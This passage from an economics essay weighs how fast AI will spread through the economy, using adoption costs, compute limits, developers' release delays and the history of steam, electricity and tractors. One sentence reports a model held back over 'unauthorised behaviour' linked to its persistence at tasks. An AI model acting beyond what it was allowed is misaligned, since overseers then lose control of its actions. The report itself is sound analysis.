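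*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, allows for a person and an AI system to share a task. It found that the cost of accuracy rises steeply as a system approaches perfection, so a firm often does best to settle for a good system and have people handle the rest. Individual firms could profitably automate vision tasks worth about 11 percent of the pay for such work, mostly in this partial way. The methods differ too much to treat this as a fall from the earlier study's 23 percent. When all firms shared one service or AI agent, much more of the work became worth automating, as in the earlier study. Li and colleagues expect people and AI to share many tasks permanently, whereas the idea of a drop-in worker assumes that firms will hand over whole jobs.

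### People as the bottleneck

Even if AI costs almost nothing and does its part very well, growth may depend on the work it doesn't do. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen imagines that AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs. Progress would then depend on how fast the US drug regulator approved them. If the regulator could judge only fifty drugs a year, it would still judge fifty when companies had five hundred to offer. Patients would gain something, since companies could submit the best fifty, but probably far less than the tenfold increase in ideas suggests.

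Cowen also draws on the O-ring model, in which the worst performer can determine a whole team's productivity. He expects people will soon be the worst performers in the work AI is best at, so a cleverer model would add little as long as it had to work with them. He also argues that the economy will respond slowly because less productive sectors tend to make up a growing share of it, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Governments run or subsidise many of these sectors, which he doubts will use AI well any time soon.

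Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. Over thirty years, that would make an economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise be. He is optimistic about the models and expects them to spread faster than electricity did. His argument about teams is strongest where people stay in the team. If a firm can hand an entire job to AI, the slowest person no longer holds the work back.

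Matthew Barnett made a related argument in an earlier online essay. He wrote that most technologies take decades to go from first development to wide impact, and that regulation would slow AI as it had slowed nuclear energy. He also thought people might be overestimating how general AI was, as people in the 1950s and 1960s had overestimated what solving chess would mean. One commenter agreed that such obstacles would delay AI's effects, but by about five years rather than decades. With a five-year delay, AI could still enter the economy much faster than electricity did, so showing that adopters cause delays doesn't settle whether the entry will be slow.

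### When friction reaches the developers

So far, the delays have come after a model's release. Anton Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that they also slow work on the next model. In his view, progress is "homeostatic", or self-regulating, because the faster companies develop AI and put it to use, the more resistance they meet and the harder it becomes to keep up the pace.

Leicht describes three ways this could happen. The first, which he considers the weakest, is that a developer that gains customers very quickly needs many more people for marketing, legal work and customer service, and may lose the culture that made its research successful. Second, customers compete with researchers for computing power. If an AI agent can work on a task for twice as long and people use it twice as much, it needs roughly four times the computing power. A threefold fall in cost would not make up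 for that, and new chip factories take years to build. Third, the public may turn against AI. Leicht compares the sudden mechanisation of weaving, which led to violent uprisings, with the slower mechanisation of farming, which gave people more time to adjust.

Leicht's argument depends more than the other arguments on who develops AI, because the same few companies train the models and serve most of the customers. Other companies could serve the customers instead, but they would still compete with the developers for chips. The argument leaves out much of what developers gain from their customers. Revenue lets them order more computers, and Leicht says that investors will want to see AI working in the real world before they pay for further progress. Rapid deployment might therefore slow research for a year or two and speed it up afterwards. Leicht concedes that people who expect AI to speed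 up its own development through better software may not find his model persuasive.

### What is left of the inference from few developers

If users cause most of the delay, the number of developers hardly affects how fast AI enters the economy. Suppose our accounting firm needs five years to rebuild its work around AI. If one developer gives everyone a good enough model in January, the firm finishes five years later. Now suppose a hundred developers release equally good models over that year, and the firm's own supplier is the last, in December. The firm finishes eleven months later than with one developer, a delay of less than a fifth of the original five years, and it could avoid that delay by changing supplier. On this view, the prediction of fast, sudden entry fails because users don't hand over their work at once, however many of them a developer can reach.

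The exception is work that firms leave to people only because each firm would have to pay for its own system. Judging by Svanberg and colleagues' figure of 88 percent, a supplier with customers across the economy could remove this obstacle. But that supplier doesn't have to be a frontier developer. A specialist company could rent a model, sell a checking service to every bakery, and spread the cost just as widely.

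### Tools that people had to fit in themselves

The strongest reply is that the evidence for long delays comes from technologies that could not help anyone adopt them. An electric motor, for example, can't redesign a factory. Most of Bresnahan's co-invention costs were for skilled work, such as programming, training and planning. If capable AI did this work cheaply, all forty people at the accounting firm would stay with their clients and the dip would almost disappear. More vision work would also be worth automating if a firm didn't have to spend $1.765 million on engineering.

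Narayanan and Kapoor's account of progress in computing supports this reply. They picture that progress as a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort needed to make a computer do something new. Some people imagine that at the top is an AI system that can do everything "out of the box". Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the effort has not fallen in the same way for important work that is hard to simulate and where errors have serious consequences. They also point out that social networks use general machine-learning methods to recommend posts, but people still had to write up to a million lines of other code by hand. This example is weaker now that assistants such as Claude Code can write much of that code.

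Their point about learning from the real world is stronger. An AI consultant might redesign an accounting firm's procedures in an afternoon, but the partners would have to wait until the tax season ended to see whether the procedures worked. They might want a second season before they stopped checking the results. Two seasons would take two years, far less than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect, so their forecast depends on other obstacles that AI can't remove, such as laws and coordination between organisations. They acknowledge in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

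In 2025, people were still doing much of the work of fitting AI into businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI had sent its engineers to help the farm-machinery maker John Deere, and farmers, use its models for tasks such as recommending how much pesticide to apply. OpenAI would have had less reason to send engineers if its models could already do the work of helping customers use them.

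## The case that few developers can hold AI back

The public can use a frontier model only if its developer provides access. When several companies have equally capable models, a single release is enough to give the public a model of that ability, so the public goes without only if every company holds back. This is more likely when there are few companies. Suppose each company tosses a coin to decide whether to withhold its model for a year. With three companies, all of them will hold back one time in eight. With ten, all of them will do so about one time in a thousand, and with a hundred, practically never.

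Real companies worry about similar dangers, watch one another and deal with some of the same governments, so a joint delay is more likely than the independent coin tosses suggest. They might also agree to delay. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that is generally smarter than people, OpenAI wrote that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

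A company that holds back a model on its own can delay public access only until a rival releases one as good. A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model, because people keep the copies they have downloaded.

### Testing and misuse

Developers test a model before releasing it, and a bad result can delay the release by longer than the test took, because the company may have to train the model further, add safeguards and test it again. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over concerns about unauthorised behaviour that came with the model's greater persistence at tasks, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

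Tests may take longer as models improve. A tester can find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but an agent that works alone for a week might do something harmful only on the sixth day. However, companies can run many tests at once and have AI read the results.

The risk of misuse is a reason to delay releasing a model even when it does what its users ask. A model that finds security holes in software is useful to both the company that wrote the software and criminals. If defenders get it first, they can fix the holes before attackers have the same tool. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that developers need to use such models quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure.

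Anthropic at first judged its Mythos class of models too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding security holes, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a public version, Claude Fable 5, followed in less than three months. But it had hard limits on questions about cybersecurity and biology, so a general release can still withhold some of a model's abilities from the public.

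### Too few computers to serve everyone

A developer can copy a model for almost nothing, but each copy needs a computer to run on. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, could produce if it ran on all 3.4 million chips of two recent Nvidia types sold by the end of 2025. Those chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. The amount of text the model can produce depends on how much input it has to process first.

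| Tokens the model reads before writing 1,000 | Tokens all these chips could write per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 (general use) | 20 billion |
| 25,000 (a typical request from a coding agent) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 (a long agent session) | 0.5 billion |

When the model's input is 16 times as long, the same chips can produce only a fortieth as much output. An accountant who asks a chatbot to polish a letter uses little capacity, while an agent that keeps a client's whole file in context uses a great deal. A shortage of chips therefore limits how heavily people use AI more than it limits how many people use it.

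Epoch AI estimated demand by supposing that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Apple or staff at Meta. Together, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Demand appeared to be growing about tenfold a year, while capacity for a model of this size was growing only 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand of 4 billion tokens per second would overtake a capacity of 20 billion in about eighteen months. For long agent sessions, that demand would already be eight times capacity.

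These estimates are very rough. Nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models customers use today, and more efficient models could free a lot of capacity. Developers can limit demand by raising prices or setting quotas, and Anthropic had already reduced its quotas at peak hours. Epoch AI expected the largest models to become more expensive while everyday users moved to smaller ones.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It used about half of its computing power that year for research and half to serve around a billion users, or one chip for every 1,150 users. One chip can serve many people when most of them ask for little, but OpenAI could not have given every user an agent that ran all day on a large model. Stopping all research would only have doubled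 the computing power available to customers.

Developers can get more computers over time. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. Epoch AI found that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so these developers could try to rent more of it. Forlini (2026) reported that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing. A shortage of computing power eases gradually as data centres open, so developers have to add users over time even when they would like to serve them all at once.

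### Keeping a model for the company's own use

A developer that sells access to a model also lets its rivals learn from it. A rival can send the model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, and so gain some of the model's ability without paying for all the research behind it. Outsiders can't do this to a model that only the developer's staff can use, so delaying release can protect a lead, though the developer loses sales in the meantime.

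Waiting is more attractive if the model is good at AI research. Suppose an hour of computing earns $10 if sold to customers but is worth $30 to the developer if used for research. The developer should then sell only the hours its researchers can't use. The research value may rise as models get better at research, while competition may lower the price customers pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, describes "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as Anthropic's core business plan. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

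A developer that holds AI back still has to pay for its computers, and customers are a more dependable source of money than investors. It can use its newest model privately and sell the previous one, but the models its customers use then fall further behind the ones inside the company.

A developer might also sell what a model makes without releasing the model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists this as a possible response to unacceptable risks. If an unreleased model designed a better battery, the battery could affect the economy even though nobody outside the company had used the model. We could then infer little from the release delay about when the economic effect began.

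### Government pressure

Governments can also delay a release. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger access to GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

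Officials can make such a request with a few phone calls when they know every company that has a comparable model. With a hundred developers, they would need something closer to a licensing office, with inspectors to find companies that ignored the request. They have much less influence over developers abroad. If a foreign company is about to release an equal model, the main effect of holding back the domestic one is that its developer loses customers.

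### Kokotajlo's scenarios

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, described several ways that very capable AI could exist for years and hardly affect the economy. His main aim in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* was to show that people might lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI before economic growth accelerated. Three of the scenarios are also relevant to how AI enters the economy.

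In one scenario, the superpowers are in a kind of cold war and most of the world's best AI research is not for sale. AI could speed up growth but doesn't, because its owners hoard it. In 2026, by contrast, the leading developers sell access to the public, but governments could bring this scenario about more easily while there are few developers to control.

In another scenario, the first human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. A government or company might pay that for advice on a few vital decisions, but not for bookkeeping. The high starting price would make AI's entry into the economy smoother, because the AI would transform the economy only once it became much cheaper or much more capable. Kokotajlo expected this scenario to count as a slow takeoff by Paul Christiano's definition.

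Today's prices are far below that level. Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to Cabili (2026), in *Anthropic is releasing a public version of its Mythos AI model*. At those prices, an agent that writes 35 tokens a second and reads 25 for each one it writes would cost less than $40 an hour. Many firms could afford that for skilled work, so a lack of computers now seems a more likely obstacle than the price of a single AI worker.

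In the remaining scenario, several years pass between the first demonstration of a technology and its use on a scale that affects world output. AI speeds up research during that lag, so by the time people have installed enough of the robots and self-driving cars invented years earlier, far more powerful technology has arrived too. Growth goes from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without a period of growth around 30 percent. At 3 percent, output takes about 23 years to double, while at 300 percent it quadruples in one. Leopold Aschenbrenner's later "sonic boom" looks similar, but he expected it because a new model would be easier to adopt than the old ones, whereas Kokotajlo imagined that research would advance faster than adoption.

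In a later review of the essay, Kokotajlo still stood by it but reported that Christiano was unconvinced. Christiano expected AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could put each one to use before a much better one appeared. OpenAI now releases a new version of its model every few months, and our accounting firm can't rebuild its procedures that quickly, which supports Kokotajlo's view. In Christiano's favour, the firm's supplier can often replace the model without changing the rest of the software, so the firm doesn't have to start again with every version.

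### The case for gradual exposure

OpenAI has argued for years that a developer should not save up its progress and release it all at once. It used to think of AGI as a single moment, so it was unusually cautious with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of malicious use. It later came to see AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and to believe that experience with the current system is the best preparation for the next. The company calls its policy of releasing successive models and learning from their use "iterative deployment".

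According to OpenAI, a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to see what AI can do, write rules and adapt the economy while the stakes are still fairly low. For example, accountants who have caught a model mismatching invoices will have some idea how to supervise one that prepares whole tax returns, and insurers will have seen some claims. If the profession went straight from spreadsheets to a model that prepared returns by itself, it would have to learn all this from more expensive mistakes.

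Scott Alexander pointed out in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a blog post about the essay, that this reasoning doesn't support full-speed research. If OpenAI released a slightly better model every week, AI's entry could be smooth and still leave accountants no time to adjust. OpenAI partly accepted this, writing that slowing down might be important to give society time, and that it expected the last stages of the transition to be fast even if the early ones were slow. OpenAI also earns money from releases, which is a reason to be a little wary of its claim that frequent releases are good for everyone.

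Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher, told Fortune (2025) that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time, but he doubted that OpenAI's new systems would always be so close to the old ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported the kind of larger change Trager had in mind, a "striking leap" in scores on many tests.

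After a leap like that, a developer can still expose people to the model gradually by admitting one group of users at a time. But only the people with access learn much. If a handful of security teams use a model for three months, they may repair a lot of software, but accountants will be no better prepared. Altman acknowledged this conflict in 2026, saying he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give users less power in exchange for more resilience.

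### A worked example of delay

A simple index shows how a release delay affects the amount of AI in use:

AI in use = adoption × depth of use × capability of released models

Suppose 40 percent of firms use AI, each for 10 percent of its work. Set the capability of the best model inside the developers at 1 in month 0, and assume that it doubles every six months. If the release delay is d months, the capability of released models in month t is

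C(t) = 2^((t − d)/6)

With a constant delay of three months, released models are always about 71 percent as capable as the best internal ones, and both double in capability every six months. The public gets the same growth in capability three months later, or a year later if the constant delay is twelve months.

Suppose the delay grows steadily from 3 to 12 months over a year and a half, then falls back to 3 in a single day.

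| Month | Capability inside developers | Released, constant 3-month delay | Released, changing delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 18, before the delay falls | 8 | 5.66 | 2 |
| 18, after the delay falls | 8 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| 24 | 16 | 11.31 | 11.31 |

While the delay grows, released capability doubles every twelve months, half as fast as capability inside the developers. When the delay falls by nine months, released capability jumps by a factor of 2^(9/6), or about 2.8. The public then has the same capability it would have had with a constant delay, but more than half of the eighteen months' progress came in one day.

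If all existing users switch to the new model that day, the index rises from 0.4 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.08 to about 0.23. The 60 percent of firms that don't use AI are unaffected, and the others still use it for only 10 percent of their work. The index would rise about as much, to 0.24, if adoption grew from 40 to 60 percent and depth of use from 10 to 20 percent, but this would probably take years.

The index doesn't measure economic value. Its units of capability are arbitrary, and a model with twice the score may be no better at matching invoices. But a small improvement could be worth a lot if it lets a firm stop checking the results. The six-month doubling is only an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

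### When delay smooths AI's entry and when it causes a jump

Delay makes AI's entry smoother when it spreads a large improvement over time. In the example, the developers could give the new model to a tenth of existing users each month. Ignoring further progress, the index would rise in ten steps of about 0.015 instead of one of 0.15. The developers could also shorten the delay as slowly as they had lengthened it. Released capability would then double every four months until the public caught up, which is fast but involves no jump.

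Holding AI back makes its entry more sudden when developers let improvements pile up and then release them to everyone at once. This happened on a small scale when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 and users went straight from GPT-6 Astra to the model in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A large jump requires all the leading developers to hold back for a while, which is more likely when there are few of them.

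How suddenly AI enters the economy depends largely on why developers were holding it back. If they lacked computers, they will admit users as data centres open. But if a government ordered the delay, it can lift the order in a day, and a company that was protecting its lead has little reason to wait once a rival has released an equal model. The biggest jump could come if developers had kept their best models for AI research, because those models might speed up progress. If capability doubled every three months, cutting the delay from twelve months to three would immediately make released models eight times as capable. Developers would still need enough computers to let everyone use the new models.

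The economy would jump too only if firms handed over more work at about the same time. They are more likely to do so if the developers announce the delay. Our accounting firm could spend the year writing procedures and training staff on the older model, then give the new one whole tax returns in its first week. If thousands of firms did the same, adoption and depth of use would jump along with capability. If the developers kept the model secret, the firm would not begin its years of rebuilding until the release date.

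## How long earlier general-purpose technologies took to spread

Economic historians have estimated how long firms took to rebuild their work around earlier technologies. Electricity had its largest effect on American productivity about 40 years after the first power stations opened. In Britain, steam had its largest effect on productivity 80 to 100 years after James Watt's engine. People who expect AI to spread slowly often cite delays like these, but the length of the delay depends on when the historian starts counting, and some of its causes don't apply to software that firms can use over the internet.

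### Electricity in factories

The best-known study is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by the economic historian Paul David. Economists at the time could not explain why productivity was growing so slowly while companies bought more and more computers. David answered that people in 1900 could have been just as puzzled about the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. Thomas Edison had invented his lightbulb in 1879, but by the turn of the century only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

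The electric share of factory power then rose to just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). The 1929 level came 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor (Devine, 1983).

Grid power was expensive until regional utilities cut their rates between about 1914 and 1917, but the design of existing factories was a larger obstacle. In a steam-powered plant, an engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners who switched to electricity usually kept this layout and had each motor turn a shaft for a group of machines. They saved some energy but still had the shafts, the belts and the old building.

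The big savings came when engineers put a separate electric motor on each machine. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a lighter building on a single floor, and managers could arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant. An owner usually needed a new factory to get these benefits, and it rarely paid to scrap one that still worked. Many owners did not build one until the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good.

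Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. This is the best historical precedent for Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that slow uptake will end in a jump. But the jump was much smaller outside manufacturing, so productivity across the whole private economy rose by 22 percent over the decade, or about 2 percent a year.

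Labour costs also contributed to the acceleration in manufacturing. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to save labour and keep good workers. David estimated that the growth of electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of his article.

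British factories electrified later than American ones but caught up quickly. Parliament set up a Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and engineers built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British manufacturing used electric power about as widely as American manufacturing did. David and Wright attribute this to a latecomer's ability to copy a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Yet British manufacturing productivity grew by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suspect that American firms gained more partly because they had long experience of coping with high wages and could hire high-school graduates, who adapted easily to new routines.

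### Steam power in Britain

Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In 1800, Britain's steam engines supplied 35,000 horsepower and its waterwheels 120,000, according to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003). Steam did not match water power until 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower. By 1870 steam supplied about nine-tenths of the total, but mines and cotton mills still used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

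Early steam engines burned too much coal to be worth buying in most places. Work that took 30 pounds of coal before Watt took 12.5 with his engine, 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-19th century and 2 by the early 20th. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, so a mill owner who kept a waterwheel in 1820 may have calculated that steam wasn't worth the money. The cost then fell to £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

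Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added each year to growth in British output per worker. The calculation for steam engines outside the railways has two parts:

contribution = (income share of steam engines × growth in steam power per worker) + yearly saving from cheaper steam power

Between 1850 and 1870, the owners of these engines earned about 1.2 percent of national income, and steam power per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.06 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. Improvements in the engines also saved 1.2 percent of national income over the twenty years, which adds another 0.06 points a year. Crafts made a similar calculation for railways.

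| Period | Engines outside the railways | Railways | Total, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | None | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | None | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

In this paper, Crafts put the delay at about 80 years. The published version, Crafts (2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's steam engine. The two figures match the beginning and end of the peak period. The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as larger and better-placed factories, but Crafts thought these also came mostly after 1850.

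Railways, a new use of steam power, affected the economy much sooner than Watt's original engines did. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 investors had built railways worth 30 percent of a year's national output. Railways' contribution to growth peaked 20 to 40 years after that line opened. If AI is a new use of computers and networks that firms already have, railways may be a better guide than Watt's engine to how soon it will affect the economy.

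### Electricity and computers compared

By one measure, information technology spread more slowly than electricity, even though the delay had shortened from 80 years or more for steam to 40 for electricity. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) dates the start of each era to the year the technology reached a 1 percent share in the median industry, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. Electricity's share of factory power levelled off around 1929, after 35 years. The share of computers and software in the capital stock was still rising more than 30 years after 1971, and Jovanovic and Rousseau expected the computer era to outlast the electric one. Households adopted personal computers about as quickly as they had adopted electricity.

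Computers spread more slowly than electricity, even though their prices fell much faster. Relative to other consumer prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper during the 20th century, while computing became about 10,000 times cheaper in four decades. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that electrical equipment may have been more profitable. They also suggest that buyers gain by waiting when a price is falling this fast.

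We can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, because a factory can run entirely on electric power, while computers will never make up all of a company's buildings and equipment.

Crafts drew almost the opposite lesson from the effect on growth. He thought that computers had affected growth quite quickly and that economists had expected too much of them. Computing and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, well above the 0.38 points that steam added in its best period. Nearly 0.2 points of the computing figure came from adjusting computer prices for quality, which Crafts did not do for steam, but the remainder was still larger than steam's contribution. Computers affected growth sooner than steam did but took longer than electricity to spread through industry, so there is no steady historical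 trend towards faster diffusion that we could extend to AI.

### How technologies reach other countries

Evidence from more countries supports the idea that technologies now arrive sooner. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over the last two centuries. They inferred each adoption date from how the technology's use later grew in that country.

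Suppose telephone use follows a curve of the same shape everywhere. A country whose curve lies 20 years to the right of another's got the telephone 20 years later. A country whose curve lies lower uses telephones less at every stage. Economists can tell a late start from low use only because the curve is not a straight line. It rises steeply at first and then flattens, so they can work out the starting date from how much a country's curve has flattened.

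On average, countries adopted the technologies 45 years after their invention, and they adopted newer ones sooner. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies, including more recent digital ones. It also finds that lags have declined, and puts the average at 41 years. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* reports that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

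The 45 years cover only the time from an invention to its arrival in a country, and most of the rise in use comes afterwards. A frontier developer can cut the arrival lag to almost nothing by letting people in most countries use a model on the day of its release. The historical trend therefore supports the view that AI will arrive quickly.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) studied 25 major technologies in 139 countries. They found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them. They linked this lower use to barriers to adoption and to distortions within industries.

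Comin and Mestieri report in the published version that differences in when technologies arrived explained a significant part of the growing income gap between countries in the 19th century. As those differences shrank, how intensively countries used the technologies mattered more. According to the later working paper, developing economies used technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. At the same ratio, if AI did 40 percent of the bookkeeping in advanced economies, it would do about 21 percent in developing ones, even if everyone got access to the model on the same day. Firms within one country may differ less in how intensively they use AI.

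### Tractors without friction

Economists usually attribute slow adoption to friction, such as the time it takes to learn about a technology or the difficulty of borrowing to buy it. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri tested whether friction was needed to explain why tractors were slow to replace horses on American farms between 1910 and 1960. Farmers had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. An earlier researcher had estimated that only half the farmers who should have owned a tractor in 1929 had one.

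Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers face no barriers to adopting tractors. Each year, farmers rent whatever amounts of tractor, horse, land and labour are most profitable, without having to learn anything or find the money for a whole tractor. When the economists used actual prices, wages and interest rates, the number of tractors in the model closely followed the real S-curve.

The price of an average tractor changed little after 1920, which makes farmers look slow to adopt it, but its quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages fell by half in the early 1930s, so it made sense to keep horses even though they needed more labour. Wages then doubled in the 1940s, and farmers bought tractors much faster. When wages are held at their 1910 level, a model of tractor adoption gives about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. The shortfall is far larger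 when quality is held at its 1910 level instead.

Part of this fit is built in, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the number of tractors relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960. The test is therefore how well the model fits the years between. The fit was also much worse when tractors in the model were a poorer substitute for horses. The study shows that sensible farmers could have adopted tractors this slowly even without friction, but it can't prove that friction was absent.

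It also takes the slow improvement of tractors as given. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) separates two sources of delay in the spread of tractors: how widely farmers used them for a given job, and how many jobs they could do. Farmers who kept horses for work that no tractor could yet do were not resisting the technology.

The same reasoning may apply to other technologies. Manuelli and Seshadri point out that American railways had a diesel locomotive by 1924 but didn't switch to diesel until the 1940s and 1950s, after the locomotives had improved and wages had risen. They also cite a study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of their final spread. Hybrid corn took only 4 to 12 years.

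### When price and quality change within months

If farmers adopted tractors slowly because tractors improved slowly, AI could spread much faster. AI models can improve more in a year than tractors did in a decade, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent in one day. On this view, an accounting firm that doesn't use AI for tax returns will switch once a model does the work well enough for less money, which could happen between one tax season and the next.

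But rapid improvement can also be a reason to wait. In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, anyone who buys a tractor just before a better one appears loses part of its value. Leaving out wear and running costs, using a machine for one year costs

price now − price next year / (1 + interest rate)

Suppose a machine costs $10,000 and the interest rate is 5 percent. If the price stays the same, a year's use costs about $476. If an equally good machine will cost $5,000 next year, a year's use costs about $5,238, eleven times as much.

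A firm that subscribes to an AI service avoids most of this loss, because it owns no machine and its supplier can replace the model. It can still lose what it spends on new procedures if a later model makes them unnecessary. Our forty-person accounting firm gave up $1.2 million in fees to rebuild its procedures, and then earned an extra $900,000 a year. Waiting a year would have meant losing that $900,000, so it would have made sense only if a better model had cut the cost of rebuilding by more than three-quarters. A similar firm that expected to gain only $300,000 a year would do better to wait a year if the cost fell by more than a quarter in that time.

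Fast improvement in AI models speeds up uses that need little preparation, such as drafting letters. It also gives firms with the most to gain good reason to rebuild their operations around AI now, while others wait for rebuilding to get cheaper. Waiting makes less sense as improvement slows, so some firms might rebuild only once the models change more slowly.

Wages also affected how quickly tractors spread. Low wages in the 1930s made it cheaper for farmers to keep using horses. Similarly, if AI lowers bookkeepers' pay, they become cheaper to employ, which would slow AI's spread even if the models kept improving.

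### What a handful of cases can show

Historians have studied only a few general-purpose technologies in detail, mostly in Britain and the United States. The cross-country studies cover more technologies, but only major ones that eventually spread to many places. The averages therefore describe how long successful technologies took to spread and can't be used to estimate how likely a new one is to succeed.

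Historians also choose the start date after they know which invention mattered.

| Start of the clock | End of the clock | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Watt's patent, 1769 | Steam equals water power in Britain, 1830 | 61 |
| First major British railway, 1830 | Steam's largest contribution to growth, 1850–1870 | 20 to 40 |
| Edison's lightbulb, 1879 | Motors supply half of US factory power, about 1919 | 40 |
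| Electricity reaches 1 percent in the median industry, 1894 | Motors supply half of US factory power, about 1919 | 25 |

Electricity took either 40 or 25 years to reach the same point, and the two rows differ only in the start date. The start date also affects estimates for AI, which could be counted from 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, or from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If AI took 40 years to have its largest effect, that effect would come in 2057 or 2062. If it took 20 years, the short end of the railway range, the effect would come in 2037 or 2042.

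David wrote in *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his argument, that the analogy has many limitations if taken very literally. He and Wright warned that earlier episodes cannot reveal "the detailed future shape of the diffusion path", because it depends on decisions that firms and governments have not yet made. They thought the history could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but could not show that a productivity surge had to follow. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb add in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* that economists have focused on what these technologies share, although each is distinct.

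The most obvious difference from AI is that steam, electricity and tractors required users to install heavy equipment. A factory owner switching to electricity had to buy motors and often put up a new building. An accounting firm can use AI on the computers it already has, so it avoids a large part of the delay that factories faced in the 1900s and 1910s. Robots and the data centres that run AI models do face this kind of delay, because they require new equipment.

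Physical equipment eventually wears out, however, and even a cautious owner then has to decide what to replace it with, which gives a new technology a chance to be adopted. David noted that a company's information and the way it is organised don't wear out. An accounting firm could keep using procedures from 1995 for as long as its clients accept them.

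## Whether technologies controlled by one or a few suppliers spread faster

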